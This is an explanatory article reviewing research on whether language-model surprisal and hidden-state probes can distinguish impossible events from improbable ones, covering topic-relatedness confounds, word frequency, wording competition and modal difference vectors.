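All six effects were significant and in the expected direction. A language model was more likely to be right when the possible word was common, related and typical, and less likely to be right when the impossible word had those properties. Relatedness matters even after allowing for frequency, but frequency improved the fit more than either of the other properties. Michaelov and colleagues call frequency a possible confound that needs further study.

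The regression left out the number of tokens in each word, which also affects a summed probability. The paper's appendix has some indirect evidence on this, in its scores for untrained models. An untrained model gives every token roughly the same tiny probability, so a word with more tokens almost always gets a lower probability. Ten untrained models favored the possible word (e.g. "doctor") over the impossible one (e.g. "stamp") only 42% of the time on average, which suggests that the possible words tend to have more tokens. In the comparison between guest and medication, however, the untrained models averaged 46%, so word length can explain only a small part of the fall to 32%.

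### Size and training don't fix it

Those ten models belong to Pythia, a family built for studying how models develop. They range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and their developers saved copies throughout training. Michaelov and colleagues tested 20 copies of each, from the untrained model to the final one, which had been trained on nearly 300 billion tokens.

| Comparison | 12 billion, untrained | 12 billion, after 8,000 steps | 12 billion, final (143,000 steps) | 14 million, final |
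|---|---|---|---|---|
| doctor over stamp | 43.9% | 99.4% | 100% | 75.5% |
| doctor over medication | 42.6% | 87.7% | 92.3% | 60.6% |
| patient over stamp | 42.6% | 94.8% | 94.8% | 74.2% |
| patient over medication | 41.9% | 71.6% | 73.5% | 56.1% |
| guest over stamp | 45.8% | 76.8% | 73.5% | 56.1% |
| guest over medication | 45.8% | 25.2% | 29.0% | 29.7% |

Training improved scores on every comparison except the last, guest against medication. The largest model ended up far ahead of the smallest on all the others, but on this one their final scores were almost the same, and both did worse than before training. The highest score any of the 200 copies achieved on it was 50.3%, by the 31-million-parameter model when it had learned almost nothing.

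Results in other families were mixed. The smallest model did better than the largest in the BLOOM, XGLM and mGPT families, but the largest did slightly better than the smallest in the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2 and Llama 3 families. Both Gemma 1 models scored at least 40%, while both Gemma 2 models scored below 20%. Michaelov and colleagues warn that the problem may get worse as models train on more data, but their results support the weaker claim that size makes little consistent difference up to 14 billion parameters.

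*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) helps explain why. The study covers more than 1,400 saved copies of models, including all the Pythia sizes and two designs that work differently from the usual transformer. Three simple quantities together explained up to 98% of the variation in the probabilities that a copy gave to words in ordinary web text: how common the word is, how often it follows the few words before it, and how similar it is in meaning to its context. In ordinary text, however, the related word is usually also the sensible one, so a model can predict such text well without learning which to favour when the two conflict.

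### Earlier signs of the problem

An earlier paper, *Collateral facilitation in humans and language models* (Michaelov and Bergen, 2022), showed that even absurd words are less surprising when they are related to the topic. It used sentences from three brain-response experiments, each with a sensible ending, an anomalous ending related to the topic, and an anomalous ending unrelated to it. For example, a commuter drives to work in her "car", her "brakes" or her "poetry", and a museum visitor waits in a long "line", "painting" or "toothbrush".

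Michaelov and Bergen tested eight models on all three sets. In 23 of the 24 combinations, the related anomaly had reliably lower surprisal than the unrelated one. BERT showed no difference on the set with the commuter. People's N400 responses show the same pattern, and Michaelov and Bergen argue that prediction alone could therefore produce it in people too. But since brakes and poetry are both absurd in this sentence, the study could not show whether relatedness would give an absurd word lower surprisal than a possible one.

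An experiment by Misra and colleagues, described in the 2025 paper, provides more direct evidence that the context itself is responsible. Adding the word "airplane" before "I wanted to become a" raised the probability that BERT gave to "pilot", although the added word gave no information about what the speaker wanted.

*Distributional Semantics Still Can't Account for Affordances* (Jones, Chang and colleagues, 2022) reports a different test, which held relatedness constant. It used 18 scenarios that Glenberg and Robertson published in 2000. In one, Marissa forgot her pillow on a camping trip and fills an old sweater with clothes, leaves or water. Leaves are an odd choice but would work, and water would not. Glenberg and Robertson chose the odd object and the useless one so that Latent Semantic Analysis rated them equally unrelated to the story.

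BERT and RoBERTa did not reliably distinguish usable objects from useless ones. GPT-3 did, giving useless objects higher surprisal on average. Jones and colleagues also asked 123 people to rate how sensible each scenario was. Whether the object would work explained 34% of the variation in their ratings, while GPT-3's surprisal explained 13%. Whether the object would work still helped predict the ratings after the researchers accounted for surprisal, so people were responding to something GPT-3's probabilities only partly reflected.

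GPT-3's result agrees with the English comparisons, in which models did better than chance when relatedness was equal. It also extends the evidence beyond living and lifeless nouns, since the reason water fails as a pillow filling is how liquids behave. But Jones and colleagues reported averages, not the share of scenarios that GPT-3 got right, and 18 scenarios are too few to estimate that share well.

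### Would people have done better?

Michaelov and colleagues did not ask people to choose between the paired sentences, so there is no human score to compare with the 32% accuracy they report. People would probably do much better if asked which event was possible, but plausibility ratings might separate the sentences less clearly. In Paczynski and Kuperberg's experiment, the closest equivalents to the guest and the medication were the gravedigger and the drum, and people rated the gravedigger only slightly more plausible. A measure that followed plausibility closely would therefore give such sentences similar scores, and a little random error could reverse the order of many pairs. But random error would only bring accuracy down towards 50%, so an accuracy of 32% requires something that consistently favours the related word.

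Figurative readings might also explain the models' failures. Vega-Mendoza and colleagues wrote their sentences to avoid such readings, and their raters found the impossible versions significantly less plausible than the possible ones. The English examples have a second literal reading that the paper does not discuss, because "by" can also mean "next to". A cure could be discovered next to some medication, but it could equally be discovered next to a stamp, and the models handled the stamp much better. The Mandarin example has no such preposition, and the models failed there too.

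"The student baffled the math problem" may instead be hard because it reverses the usual roles, since math problems often baffle students. Both models and people's N400 tend to respond weakly to role reversals. The test sentences in the two languages may therefore contain somewhat different errors, even though the accuracies are similar.

Chance is an unlikely explanation, even though the sets are small. With 155 pairs, a model guessing at random would usually score between 42% and 58%. Only two of the 40 English models, both from the BLOOM family, scored in that range. For the Mandarin set, the range is about 37% to 63%, so individual scores are less informative. The 40 models were also tested on the same sentences and trained on overlapping web text, so their results are not independent.

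One other team, Lepori and colleagues, has repeated the English test, using pairs such as research funded by a "traveler" or a "microscope". They report that the pairs "systematically misled" probability estimates, although the same models' hidden states reliably separated the two cases. All of their models except GPT-2 and the smallest OLMo 2 were also in the original study, so the repeat makes a scoring mistake less likely but adds little evidence about other models.

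Nobody appears to have published a test of these pairs on a model released in 2026. The largest models in the original study had 14 billion parameters, far fewer than GPT-3 had in 2020, and much larger models might behave differently. The study used only base models because Michaelov and colleagues wanted to know whether models use their knowledge when predicting text, not whether they can answer questions about it. A model that assigns a high probability to the medication sentence might still answer correctly if asked whether a medication can discover a cure.

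### Why the averages still look orderly

The two studies mostly agree after allowing for how closely each word relates to the topic, although a score of 32% seems to contradict Hu and colleagues' orderly averages. Judging by their examples, Hu and colleagues compared an improbable word that fits the topic, such as "airfryer", with a nonsensical one that does not, such as "sigh". The equivalent comparison here is between the patient and the stamp.

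| Earlier comparison | Which word fits the topic? | Earlier accuracy | Nearest equivalent here | Accuracy here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher buying a laptop, or the reverse (Kauf and colleagues) | same words in both | 93–98% | doctor over medication | 93% |
| Airfryer or sigh (Hu and colleagues) | the possible one | 91–94% | patient over stamp | 95% |
| Airfryer or freezer (Hu and colleagues) | both | 71–81% | patient over medication | 75% |
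| None | the impossible one | none | guest over medication | 32% |

The results match more closely than the differences between the studies would suggest. The studies used different models, and the freezer example violates a law of nature, while the medication example violates a verb's requirement. Still, the match shows that the findings don't contradict each other. Surprisal rises steadily from probable events to nonsense in materials where the words also become less related to the topic, but the order can reverse in materials where they don't.

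Whether ungrammatical sentences have the highest surprisal also depends on the materials. Hu and colleagues found the highest surprisal for ungrammatical endings. Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), using their own sentences, found that semantically odd sentences consistently had higher surprisal than ungrammatical ones. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, their paper, uses "impossible" to mean ungrammatical.

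The comparison that models fail uses artificial sentences, but it is relevant to detecting impossible statements in real text. Someone writing about a disease is unlikely to say by mistake that a stamp cured it. An absurd error would more probably involve a medication, a hospital or a virus, all of which fit the topic. Some true statements, meanwhile, involve people or things that nobody would expect in such a text. A filter that relied on surprisal would tend to flag these true statements before absurd ones whose words fit the topic.

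## Why does surprisal mix impossibility with other things, and can it be corrected?

Several things besides fitting the topic lower a sentence's surprisal without making the event more possible, including common words, short length, standard phrasing and subjects that people like to write about. Researchers have found ways to reduce some of these influences, and several work well in experiments. But most of these methods need something that a detector reading ordinary text would lack, such as a second sentence for comparison.

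### Two probabilities in one number

A writer has to decide what to write about and then how to put it. The probability of a sentence is therefore roughly a product:

$$P(\text{sentence}) \approx P(\text{someone writes about the event}) \times P(\text{this wording} \mid \text{the event})$$

Because surprisal is a logarithm, a sentence's surprisal is roughly the surprisal of the event it describes plus the surprisal of its wording. Hu and colleagues use a similar formula to separate the message from its grammar, but they count the choice of wording as part of the message. For impossible events, it is more useful to separate the wording from the event.

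The following example uses invented figures, in bits.

| Sentence | Event | Wording | Total surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor got drunk. | 20 | 3 | 23 |
| The man walked through the wall. | 24 | 3 | 27 |
| The physician became inebriated. | 20 | 12 | 32 |

In this example, people write about drunk doctors 16 times as often as about men walking through walls, so when both events are described in everyday words, the impossible one has a surprisal 4 bits higher. The third sentence describes the same possible event as the first, but its rare words add 9 bits. The impossible sentence is therefore 32 times as probable as the third, and any surprisal cut-off that flags the impossible sentence will also flag the third.

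Neither part of the sum measures possibility. Even if a correction perfectly removed the effect of wording, the remainder would reflect how often people write about an event, which is only loosely related to whether the event could happen.

This is why impossibility is harder to isolate than bad grammar. The two sentences in a good grammatical pair share the same message, so comparing their surprisal cancels the message's effect. Impossibility is part of the message, so the same comparison would cancel it too.

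### Common words and short sentences

A rare word raises surprisal whether the sentence is true or absurd. In Michaelov and colleagues' regression on pairs like "guest" and "medication", word frequency improved the fit more than relatedness did.

Sentence length affects surprisal because each extra token multiplies the sentence's probability by a number below one. Hu and colleagues' argument about ungrammatical sentences also applies to impossible ones. A model gives "The laptop bought the teacher" some probability above zero. True sentences can be any length, so there are infinitely many of them, but the probabilities of all sentences can't add up to more than one. Infinitely many true sentences must therefore be less probable than the one about the laptop.

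### Many ways to say one thing

Possible events can also lose probability because there are many good ways to describe them. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a multiple-choice question about what someone should use to submerge himself in water. The options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. Only the whirlpool bath makes sense, but a language model spreads its probability over every possible answer, including unlisted ones such as "bathtub" and "a bathtub". These take most of the probability the model gives to the idea of a bath, so "puddle" can get a higher probability than "whirlpool bath".

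The effect can make a true answer less probable than a false one. GPT-3 gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada" as the answer to which nation in North America is the most populous. If the correct option is written as "U.S. of A." instead, GPT-3 gives "Canada" the higher probability.

*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures this competition. For each option, it subtracts the probability of the listed wording from the total probability of all wordings of the same idea, then adds up the differences. It also identifies when competition can't change which option ranks first. Suppose a model gives one option a probability of 0.60, the next 0.25 and all other text 0.15. Even if all 0.15 went to synonyms of the second option, that idea would reach only 0.40, so the first would still rank higher. Multiple-choice tests can meet this condition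 because the question narrows down the answers. Running text rarely does, since almost any sentence could continue in many other ways.

### What people choose to write about

The event part of the sum is also distorted, because people tend to write about what is new or unusual and leave out what everyone knows. Gordon and Van Durme described this tendency, called reporting bias, in 2013. This is why people write about dying more than breathing.

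Reporting bias lowers the surprisal of unusual events relative to dull ones, which makes low surprisal a less reliable sign that an event is common. Its effect on impossible events is less obvious. Nobody can report them as news, but they appear in ghost stories, jokes, dreams and physics lessons. A man walking through a wall makes a better story than a man standing two metres from one, so a model trained on a lot of fiction might well assign lower surprisal to the impossible event.

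Fiction also changes what should be surprising within a single text. *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* (Kauf, Lenci and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 100 short scenarios. In one, "The girl had a little beak and a bright yellow tail" follows a sentence about either the girl dressing up as a canary or a cute child. Across six models, the key word, such as "beak", was less surprising after the context that made it plausible in 90% to 99% of scenarios. When the researchers scored the whole sentence instead, the figure fell to between 76% and 84%.

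The drop occurs because the models adjust quickly. Once "beak" has appeared, a yellow tail is fairly predictable whether or not anyone mentioned a costume. The later words then dilute the signal from the odd word. An experimenter can avoid this by scoring only the critical word, but a detector isn't told which word that is, and the most surprising word would often be a name or a number.

Some contexts make odd events likely without indicating which ones. *Unpredictable But Expected* (Liu, Oh and Demberg, 2026) uses a scenario from a reading experiment. Mary is described as a surprising person who never does things as expected, and she digs a hole with either a shovel or a fork. In another set of scenarios, from Jiang and Filik, the story is introduced as a dream. Without any such introduction, the models gave the ordinary word a higher probability than the odd one every time.

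Introductions that described Mary as surprising raised the probability of the odd word clearly more often than those that announced a dream. In four models for which Liu and colleagues give figures, the first kind raised it in 77% to 85% of cases and the second in only 46% to 67%, or as few as 38% when they scored the whole sentence. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were at most 25 items of each kind.

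When the introduction presents Mary as surprising, people tend to find the sentence easier to read by its end if she uses the fork. None of the nine models showed this reversal at the critical word, where "shovel" had lower average surprisal in every model. Liu and colleagues explain that the introduction makes hundreds of odd tools slightly more likely, but no single one becomes more likely than the shovel. When Llama-3.1-8B completed the sentence itself, its suggestions included a bowling ball, a toothpick and a dog, but "shovel" was still the most probable. The problem resembles competition between wordings. A reader can expect something odd without predicting what it will be, but surprisal is always calculated for a particular word.

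### Different faults, similar scores

Surprisal also rises for faults unrelated to impossibility. Leivada and colleagues started with 50 ordinary sentences, such as "John was craving a glass of cold water", and changed the ending of each in four ways. "Cold beer" is less common but fine. "Cold tears" is strange, although people can drink tears. "Cold laptops" is a selectional violation, because nobody can drink a laptop. "Water cold" is ungrammatical.

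The laptop version raised surprisal the most on average, while the tears version and the ungrammatical version raised it by similar amounts. Only one of the eight models reliably distinguished those two, assigning higher surprisal to the tears version. Individual sentence scores overlapped heavily across the three odd versions, and some overlapped with the scores of normal sentences.

Differences in word frequency did not significantly predict surprisal in this study, which seems to conflict with Michaelov and colleagues' result. But the set was small, and the faults had such large effects that a modest effect of frequency would have been hard to detect.

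Leivada and colleagues object that most experiments include only one kind of fault, which makes high surprisal look like a sign of that fault. Their objection is about grammar, but it applies equally to impossible events. A sentence in a real document might be surprising because it describes something impossible, such as a laptop in a glass, or because it contains a typing error, an unusual name or a vivid turn of phrase.

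### Comparing matched sentences

Minimal pairs are the most successful correction. Swapping the nouns in "The teacher bought the laptop" gives "The laptop bought the teacher", which has the same words, so the effects of word frequency and sentence length cancel almost completely. The remaining difference in surprisal comes mostly from the events described, but it still reflects how well each event suits the topic and how often people write about it.

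A detector is given only one sentence, so it would need to write the matching one itself. *STRIVE* (Baghel, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2026) shows how difficult it is to write well-matched sentences. The study used language models to write sets of four sentences that differ only in who performs an action. In one set, the person catching a soccer ball by hand on the field is a goalie (clearly plausible), a referee (somewhat plausible), a hockey player (somewhat implausible) or a ballerina (clearly implausible).

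OpenAI's GPT-5.1 got all four levels right in 52% of sets on its first attempt and in 87% after revisions guided by feedback. GPT-5.1 also graded the sets, which may have inflated these scores. Fewer sets passed every check (28% at first and 75% after revision), partly because the four people also had to look different enough for pictures.

Comparing a sentence with a good alternative would not solve the problem either. Suppose a detector is given a sentence saying that a guest discovered a cure, and generates a version about a doctor for comparison. The guest sentence will probably have higher surprisal than the doctor sentence, but so would a sentence saying that a medication discovered a cure. The comparison therefore doesn't distinguish an improbable event, like the guest's discovery, from an impossible one, like the medication's.

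### Adjusting for length and frequency

Other corrections work on a single sentence. The simplest is mean surprisal per token, which adjusts for length but does little to correct for rare words.

Hu and colleagues tested how well such adjustments separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences when the sentences are not matched in pairs. They used two models and five scores: the raw log probability, the mean per token, and three versions that subtract what the words would score in a random sequence. The mean and a frequency-adjusted mean did best, but no combination of model and score achieved an AUROC above 0.75. The same models identified the grammatical sentence in about 80% of matched pairs.

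Those two figures are closer than they look, because AUROC is equivalent to accuracy on randomly paired sentences. The best adjustments therefore came within about five percentage points of the accuracy on properly matched pairs, though the two tests used somewhat different sentences. But an AUROC of 0.75 is too low for a useful detector, and impossibility is probably harder to detect than ungrammaticality. Adjusting for length and frequency also leaves the probability of the event, and all its distortions, unchanged.

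Holtzman and colleagues propose subtracting the surprisal of the same words in a neutral context. For the question about the bath, the neutral context is "the answer is". Suppose, with invented figures, that "whirlpool bath" has a surprisal of 13 bits after the question and 22 after the neutral phrase, while "puddle" has 11 and 15. "Puddle" has the lower raw surprisal. But the question makes "whirlpool bath" 9 bits less surprising and "puddle" only 4 bits less, so the corrected score favours "whirlpool bath".

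The table shows how the largest GPT-3 model did on four of their multiple-choice tests.

| Test | Raw probability | Mean per token | Neutral context subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 33% | 44% | 58% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 61% | 57% | 67% |
| ARC-Easy (easier school science) | 74% | 67% | 63% |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 58% | 77% | 54% |

Subtracting the neutral context helped on most of the tests in the study, and the gain on OpenBookQA was large. But each of the three scores was the best on at least one test in the table, so someone building a detector would need to choose among them using labelled examples of the kind of text it will check.

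The method also needs a list of possible answers and a neutral phrase that someone has written for the task, and a sentence in the middle of an article has neither. A program could use overall word frequency instead, as Hu and colleagues did in some of their scores, but this might increase the influence of the topic. After the subtraction, the score measures how much the context raises a word's probability, which is close to a definition of relatedness. "The cure for the disease was discovered by the" surely raises the probability of "medication" more than that of "guest", so the correction would probably make the models' worst comparison even worse, though none of these studies tested it on those pairs.

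### Asking the model outright

Researchers can ask an instruction-following model whether an event is plausible. In principle, this avoids the problem, because the answer need not depend on how common the words are.

Kauf, Lenci and colleagues compared log probabilities with direct questions in three models with 7 billion parameters each: Mistral, Falcon and MPT. They tested each as a base model and again after instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests. Log probabilities gave consistent results across all six versions. Direct questions worked only with Mistral, while Falcon and MPT did no better than guessing on any prompt.

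Mistral's scores on pairs like the boy and his nanny show how much the form of the question matters.

| Method | Base model | Instruction-tuned model | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the log probabilities of both sentences | 82% | 73% | 50% |
| Ask which of the two is more plausible | 63% | 84% | 50% |
| Ask for a rating of each from 1 to 7 | 46% | 61% | 50% |
| Ask of each whether it is plausible, yes or no | 14% | 46% | 25% |

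*In the last row, a model had to answer correctly for both sentences. People's ratings put the two sentences in the right order for 95% of the pairs.*

The best question did better than log probabilities, but it required giving the model both sentences at once. A detector would have to use the yes-or-no question, which needs only one sentence, and the instruction-tuned Mistral answered that question correctly for both sentences in a pair less than half the time. Kauf and colleagues suggest that prompts can underestimate what a model has learned, because the model must also interpret the question and answer in the required form.

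Instruction tuning did not improve the log probabilities. Across three models and three sets of sentences, accuracy fell in five cases, stayed the same in three and rose in one. The largest drop was Mistral's, from 82% to 73%. The other changes were small, but they matter because the chatbots people use are instruction-tuned. Developers also increasingly restrict access to newer models' log probabilities, and without them the only option is to ask the model.

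More recent models answer such questions much better. Baghel and colleagues had eight students rate 120 sentences like those about the soccer ball on a four-point scale, and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. GPT-5.1 agreed with the students (0.530) about as well as they agreed with each other (0.529). Of the other five models tested, only Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 also agreed with the students that well.

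GPT-5.1 had an advantage over a detector because its prompt presented all four sentences of a set together. The students disagreed most about sentences near the boundary, such as the one about the hockey player, and the best model classified only 57% of these correctly. All the examples in the soccer set could happen, even the ballerina's catch, so the study tests degrees of plausibility more than the difference between unlikely and impossible.

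Asking a model directly can also fail when the context excuses an odd event. Liu and colleagues asked reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, to rate how expected a word was from 0 to 100. When the story signalled that something surprising had happened, the models rated Mary's fork as more expected than her shovel, a ranking that surprisal had never produced. But this effect depended on explicit cues such as the word "surprising", and it disappeared when the only cue was that one friend had bothered to text another about something. In the dream stories, the models concluded in their written reasoning 57% of the time that the odd event did not fit, although the story had said it was a dream.

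## Do models represent impossibility separately from word probability?

The probability a model assigns to a sentence depends on whether the event it describes is possible, but also on its topic, its wording and how often people write about such events. The model computes this probability from its hidden states, which may represent these influences separately. A simple calculation on hidden states can often identify which of two matched sentences describes the less possible event, even where sentence probability usually gives the wrong answer. It is less clear whether the calculation measures impossibility itself, and whether models use this information when they generate text.

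### Reading plausibility layer by layer

Kauf and colleagues gave their plausibility probes one hidden state per sentence, from a marker token that represents the whole sentence. To estimate the best achievable accuracy, they trained similar probes on people's plausibility ratings.

For pairs like the teacher and the laptop, the probes reached this ceiling in the late layers, and in some models by the middle layers. For pairs like the nanny and the boy, the probes rose above chance later and generally stayed below the ceiling. So the gap between selectional violations and unlikely events appears in the models' hidden states as well as in their probabilities.

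A probe trained only on the laptop pairs transferred poorly to the nanny pairs. Kauf and colleagues concluded that models represent a violation of a verb's requirements differently from an ordinary improbability. But probes trained on the nanny pairs were about as accurate on the laptop pairs as on new nanny pairs, so the two distinctions must share something. A probe tends to learn the easiest cue. For the laptop pairs, detecting an inanimate agent may be enough, but that doesn't help determine whether a nanny or a boy is more likely to do the tutoring.

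Some of the probes relied on even simpler cues. In early layers, probes trained on active sentences and tested on passive ones, or the reverse, did worse than guessing, probably because they had learned something about word order. "The laptop bought the teacher" and "The laptop was bought by the teacher" both start with an inanimate noun, but only the first is implausible. Probes trained on both forms did not have this problem, so the hidden states also contain information about plausibility that doesn't depend on whether the sentence is active or passive.

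All these probes compared plausible sentences with implausible ones. None had to tell an impossible event from an unlikely one.

### How a modal difference vector works

Lepori and colleagues made that comparison, using a method with almost no training. They call its product a modal difference vector, because philosophers use "modal" for questions about what is possible or necessary. The vector is the average difference between the hidden states of paired sentences from two categories:

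$$\bar{v} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(r_i^{+} - r_i^{-}\right)$$

Here $r_i^{+}$ is the hidden state for, for example, an impossible sentence, and $r_i^{-}$ is the one for its improbable partner. Both come from the full stop at the end of the sentence, after the model has processed every word.

To score a new sentence, the researchers use the numbers in the vector as weights on the sentence's hidden state, as in a linear probe but without a threshold. They then compare two sentences and count the one with the higher score as impossible. The following example uses invented hidden states with only two numbers each, while real ones have hundreds or thousands.

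| Someone… | Category | Hidden state | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| baked a cake inside an airfryer | improbable | (2, 6) | 12 |
| baked a cake inside a freezer | physically impossible | (6, 6) | 24 |
| chilled a drink using snow | improbable | (1, 1) | 4 |
| chilled a drink using fire | physically impossible | (3, 3) | 12 |
| is about to clean a road | improbable | (1, 4) | 7 |
| is about to clean a cloud | physically impossible | (3, 2) | 11 |

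The vector comes from the cake and drink sentences. Changing airfryer to freezer shifts the hidden state by (4, 0), and changing snow to fire shifts it by (2, 2), so the average is (3, 1). The cleaning sentences were not used to build the vector. The road sentence scores 3 × 1 + 1 × 4 = 7 and the cloud sentence scores 3 × 3 + 1 × 2 = 11, so the method correctly identifies the cloud sentence as impossible.

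### Training on freezers, testing on microscopes

Lepori and colleagues built their vectors from the 70 items written by Hu and colleagues, with one vector for each of the six possible pairs of the four ending categories. To choose a layer for each vector, they built it from four fifths of the items, tested it on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until they had tested on every item. They then rebuilt the vector at the best layer from all the items.

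The real test was whether the vectors worked on sentences that other researchers had written for other purposes.

| Sentences | Role | Why the event can't happen | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | building the vectors | breaks a law of nature, or puts an abstract noun where the phrase needs a concrete one | baking a cake inside a freezer, or inside a sigh |
| Goulding, Khan and colleagues, 2024 | test | breaks a law of nature, including biological ones | being born with 2 wings |
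| Vega-Mendoza and colleagues | test | a lifeless thing is the agent | research funded by a microscope |
| Kauf and colleagues | test | a lifeless thing is the agent | a laptop buying a teacher |

Two of the test sets are adversarial, with pairs designed to defeat shortcuts. In the sentences by Vega-Mendoza and colleagues, the impossible agent (a microscope) fits the topic and the possible one (a traveler) does not. Kauf and colleagues use the same words in both versions of a sentence.

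The 11 models were four sizes of GPT-2, two of Llama 3.2, three of OLMo 2 and two of Gemma 2. The largest, an OLMo 2 model, had 13 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers compared the vectors with three other ways of ranking the same pairs. The most important was sentence probability. The other two used random directions and principal components, which are the directions along which hidden states vary most, measured across Wikipedia sentences. The researchers selected both on labelled items, as they had the vectors, so being able to choose among many layers does not by itself explain why the vectors did better.

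### More reliable than probability in the larger models

In the five models with at least 2 billion parameters, the vectors matched or beat sentence probability on every comparison the test sets allowed, sometimes by a wide margin. They also remained accurate on both kinds of adversarial pair. Sentence probability did well on the reordered sentences about teachers and laptops but systematically got the sentences about microscopes and travelers wrong. Principal components did well on the microscope and traveler sentences but poorly on the reordered ones.

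This is good evidence that hidden states contain information about possibility that the output probabilities obscure. The models that gave the microscope sentence a higher probability than the traveler sentence still ranked the two correctly in their hidden states a few layers earlier.

There is less evidence that the vectors separate unlikely events from physically impossible ones. Of the three test sets, only the one by Goulding, Khan and colleagues includes events that break laws of nature, so the transfer result depends on a single set. A Brown University press release, *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?* (2026), reports that the vectors were roughly 85% accurate on improbable versus impossible events, but it doesn't identify the sentences. In the models that Hu and colleagues tested, surprisal ranked between 71% and 81% of such pairs correctly. The models, the scoring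 and perhaps the sentences differ, but the improvement here looks moderate, whereas on the microscope pairs surprisal failed and the vectors succeeded. None of the test sets contains both physical impossibilities and selectional violations, so none could show whether the vectors separate the two in new sentences.

Results in the six smaller models were mixed. The vectors always did worse than in the larger models, and sentence probability distinguished probable events from selectional violations better than the vectors did. Lepori and colleagues infer that these models have no single direction that covers both a cake inside a sigh and a laptop that buys things. Four of the six are versions of GPT-2, a 2019 model trained on far less text than the others, so age and training data may explain part of the apparent effect of size.

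### Could the vectors be reading something simpler?

Principal components computed from ordinary Wikipedia sentences did well on the microscope and traveler pairs, which suggests that these pairs are easier than they look. One possible shortcut is the last noun. In the example, the possible sentence ends in a person and the impossible one in a thing, so any direction that separates people from things would classify the pair correctly. The same direction would fail on "The laptop bought the teacher", where the impossible version ends in a person. Principal components did fail there, while the modal difference vectors did not.

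That makes the shortcut an unlikely explanation for the vectors but doesn't quite exclude it, because the two tests use different vectors. The teacher's laptop is a probable event, and the traveler's funding is an improbable one. The shortcut is also unlikely because the vectors came from sentences that mostly ended in things or abstractions, such as air fryers and sighs, which offer little opportunity to learn about people.

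Abstractness is a more serious concern. In Hu and colleagues' items, "a freezer" and "a sigh" differ in how well they fit the phrase, but a freezer is also an object and a sigh isn't. A vector built from such pairs could measure only how abstract the last noun is. Frequency may contribute too. Lepori and colleagues describe the four categories as about equally frequent in text, but Hu and colleagues found that the nonsensical endings occurred more often than the others.

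To find out what the vectors respond to, Lepori and colleagues compared sentences' scores with people's ratings of the same sentences. Most of the ratings came from an existing collection of 2,000 short sentences, which people had judged on qualities such as how grammatical, emotional and easy to picture they were.

- Scores on the probable–improbable vector rose and fell with how likely people considered the event, and much less with anything else.
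- Scores on the improbable–impossible vector were related to likelihood, but also to ease of picturing, to whether the sentence made sense, and to grammar.
- Scores on the vector between physical impossibilities and selectional violations were related mainly to how easily people could picture the sentence and how much it brought physical objects or places to mind.

Lepori and colleagues suggest that people may distinguish impossible events from nonsensical ones by trying to imagine them. People can easily picture a cake baking inside a freezer but not inside a sigh. However, sentences about abstract things, such as "The interest rate fell", are hard to picture even when they are true. A vector that measured only how abstract the nouns are would show the same correlations.

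Abstractness cannot explain all of the results, because the vectors in the larger models correctly ranked "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher", which contain the same nouns and so have the same average abstractness. In those models, the vectors for selectional violations seem to measure something broader than the contrast used to produce them. The improbable–impossible vector is harder to interpret because it was related to so many kinds of rating.

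### The same distinction comes last

Lepori and colleagues also traced when each distinction becomes readable, using only Hu and colleagues' items. They compared models of increasing size, successive layers within the larger models, and copies of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 saved during training. The distinctions became readable in much the same order in all three comparisons.

1. Selectional violations separated from everything else.
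2. Probable events separated from physically impossible ones.
3. Probable events separated from improbable ones.
4. Improbable events separated from physically impossible ones.

Brown University says the vectors start to emerge in models with more than 2 billion parameters. That fits how the vectors perform on new sets of sentences, but smaller models could already separate selectional violations within the original 70 items.

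The distinction between improbable and physically impossible events also emerged last in surprisal. This agreement is reassuring, but the results are not independent, because both studies used the same sentences and models from the same family. However, surprisal separated the categories about equally well in small and large models, while the vectors did so better in larger models.

Unclear labels don't easily explain why the distinction between improbable and impossible events comes last. When people sorted Hu and colleagues' phrases, they often called improbable events probable but rarely called them impossible. If unclear labels were limiting the vectors, probable and improbable events should have been the hardest to separate.

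### Where people disagree

People disagree about how to classify many events. "Someone cleaned the floor with a hat" strikes some people as impossible and others as merely odd. Lepori and colleagues tested whether the vectors could predict this disagreement. They scored each sentence on three vectors (probable–improbable, improbable–impossible, and impossible–nonsensical), then fitted a regression to predict the share of people who would choose each label from those scores. They tested the regression on each sentence after fitting it to all the others.

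The table compares predictions from Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) for six events from the set by Goulding, Khan and colleagues. Adults had judged each event in the set possible or impossible.

| Someone is about to… | People who called it possible | Predicted from vectors | Predicted from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a car | 100% | 99% | 70% |
| clean a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
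| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

Predictions from the vectors match people's judgments closely for cleaning and less closely for sleep, where they put the chance that someone could stay awake for five years at one in four. Predictions from sentence probability barely change. Replacing "hours" with "years" makes an ordinary event impossible, but it changes the sentence's probability very little compared with the other factors that affect it.

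These examples were chosen to illustrate the result, but the vectors also did better overall on this set and two others. Their predictions correlated more strongly with people's answers, had smaller errors, and better identified which sentences people would disagree about. The comparison with sentence probability is a little unfair, since the vectors gave the regression three scores per sentence and sentence probability gave it only one. But principal components and random directions also provided three scores, and they too did worse than the vectors.

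The result for Hu and colleagues' phrases, one of the two other sets, is partly circular. The regression left out each phrase in turn, but the paper describes building the vectors from all 70 items, including the phrase being predicted. The six events in the table avoid this problem because they were not used to build the vectors. Lepori and colleagues also kept any sentence that at least four people had judged, and with so few judges, the measured share can be far from the true one.

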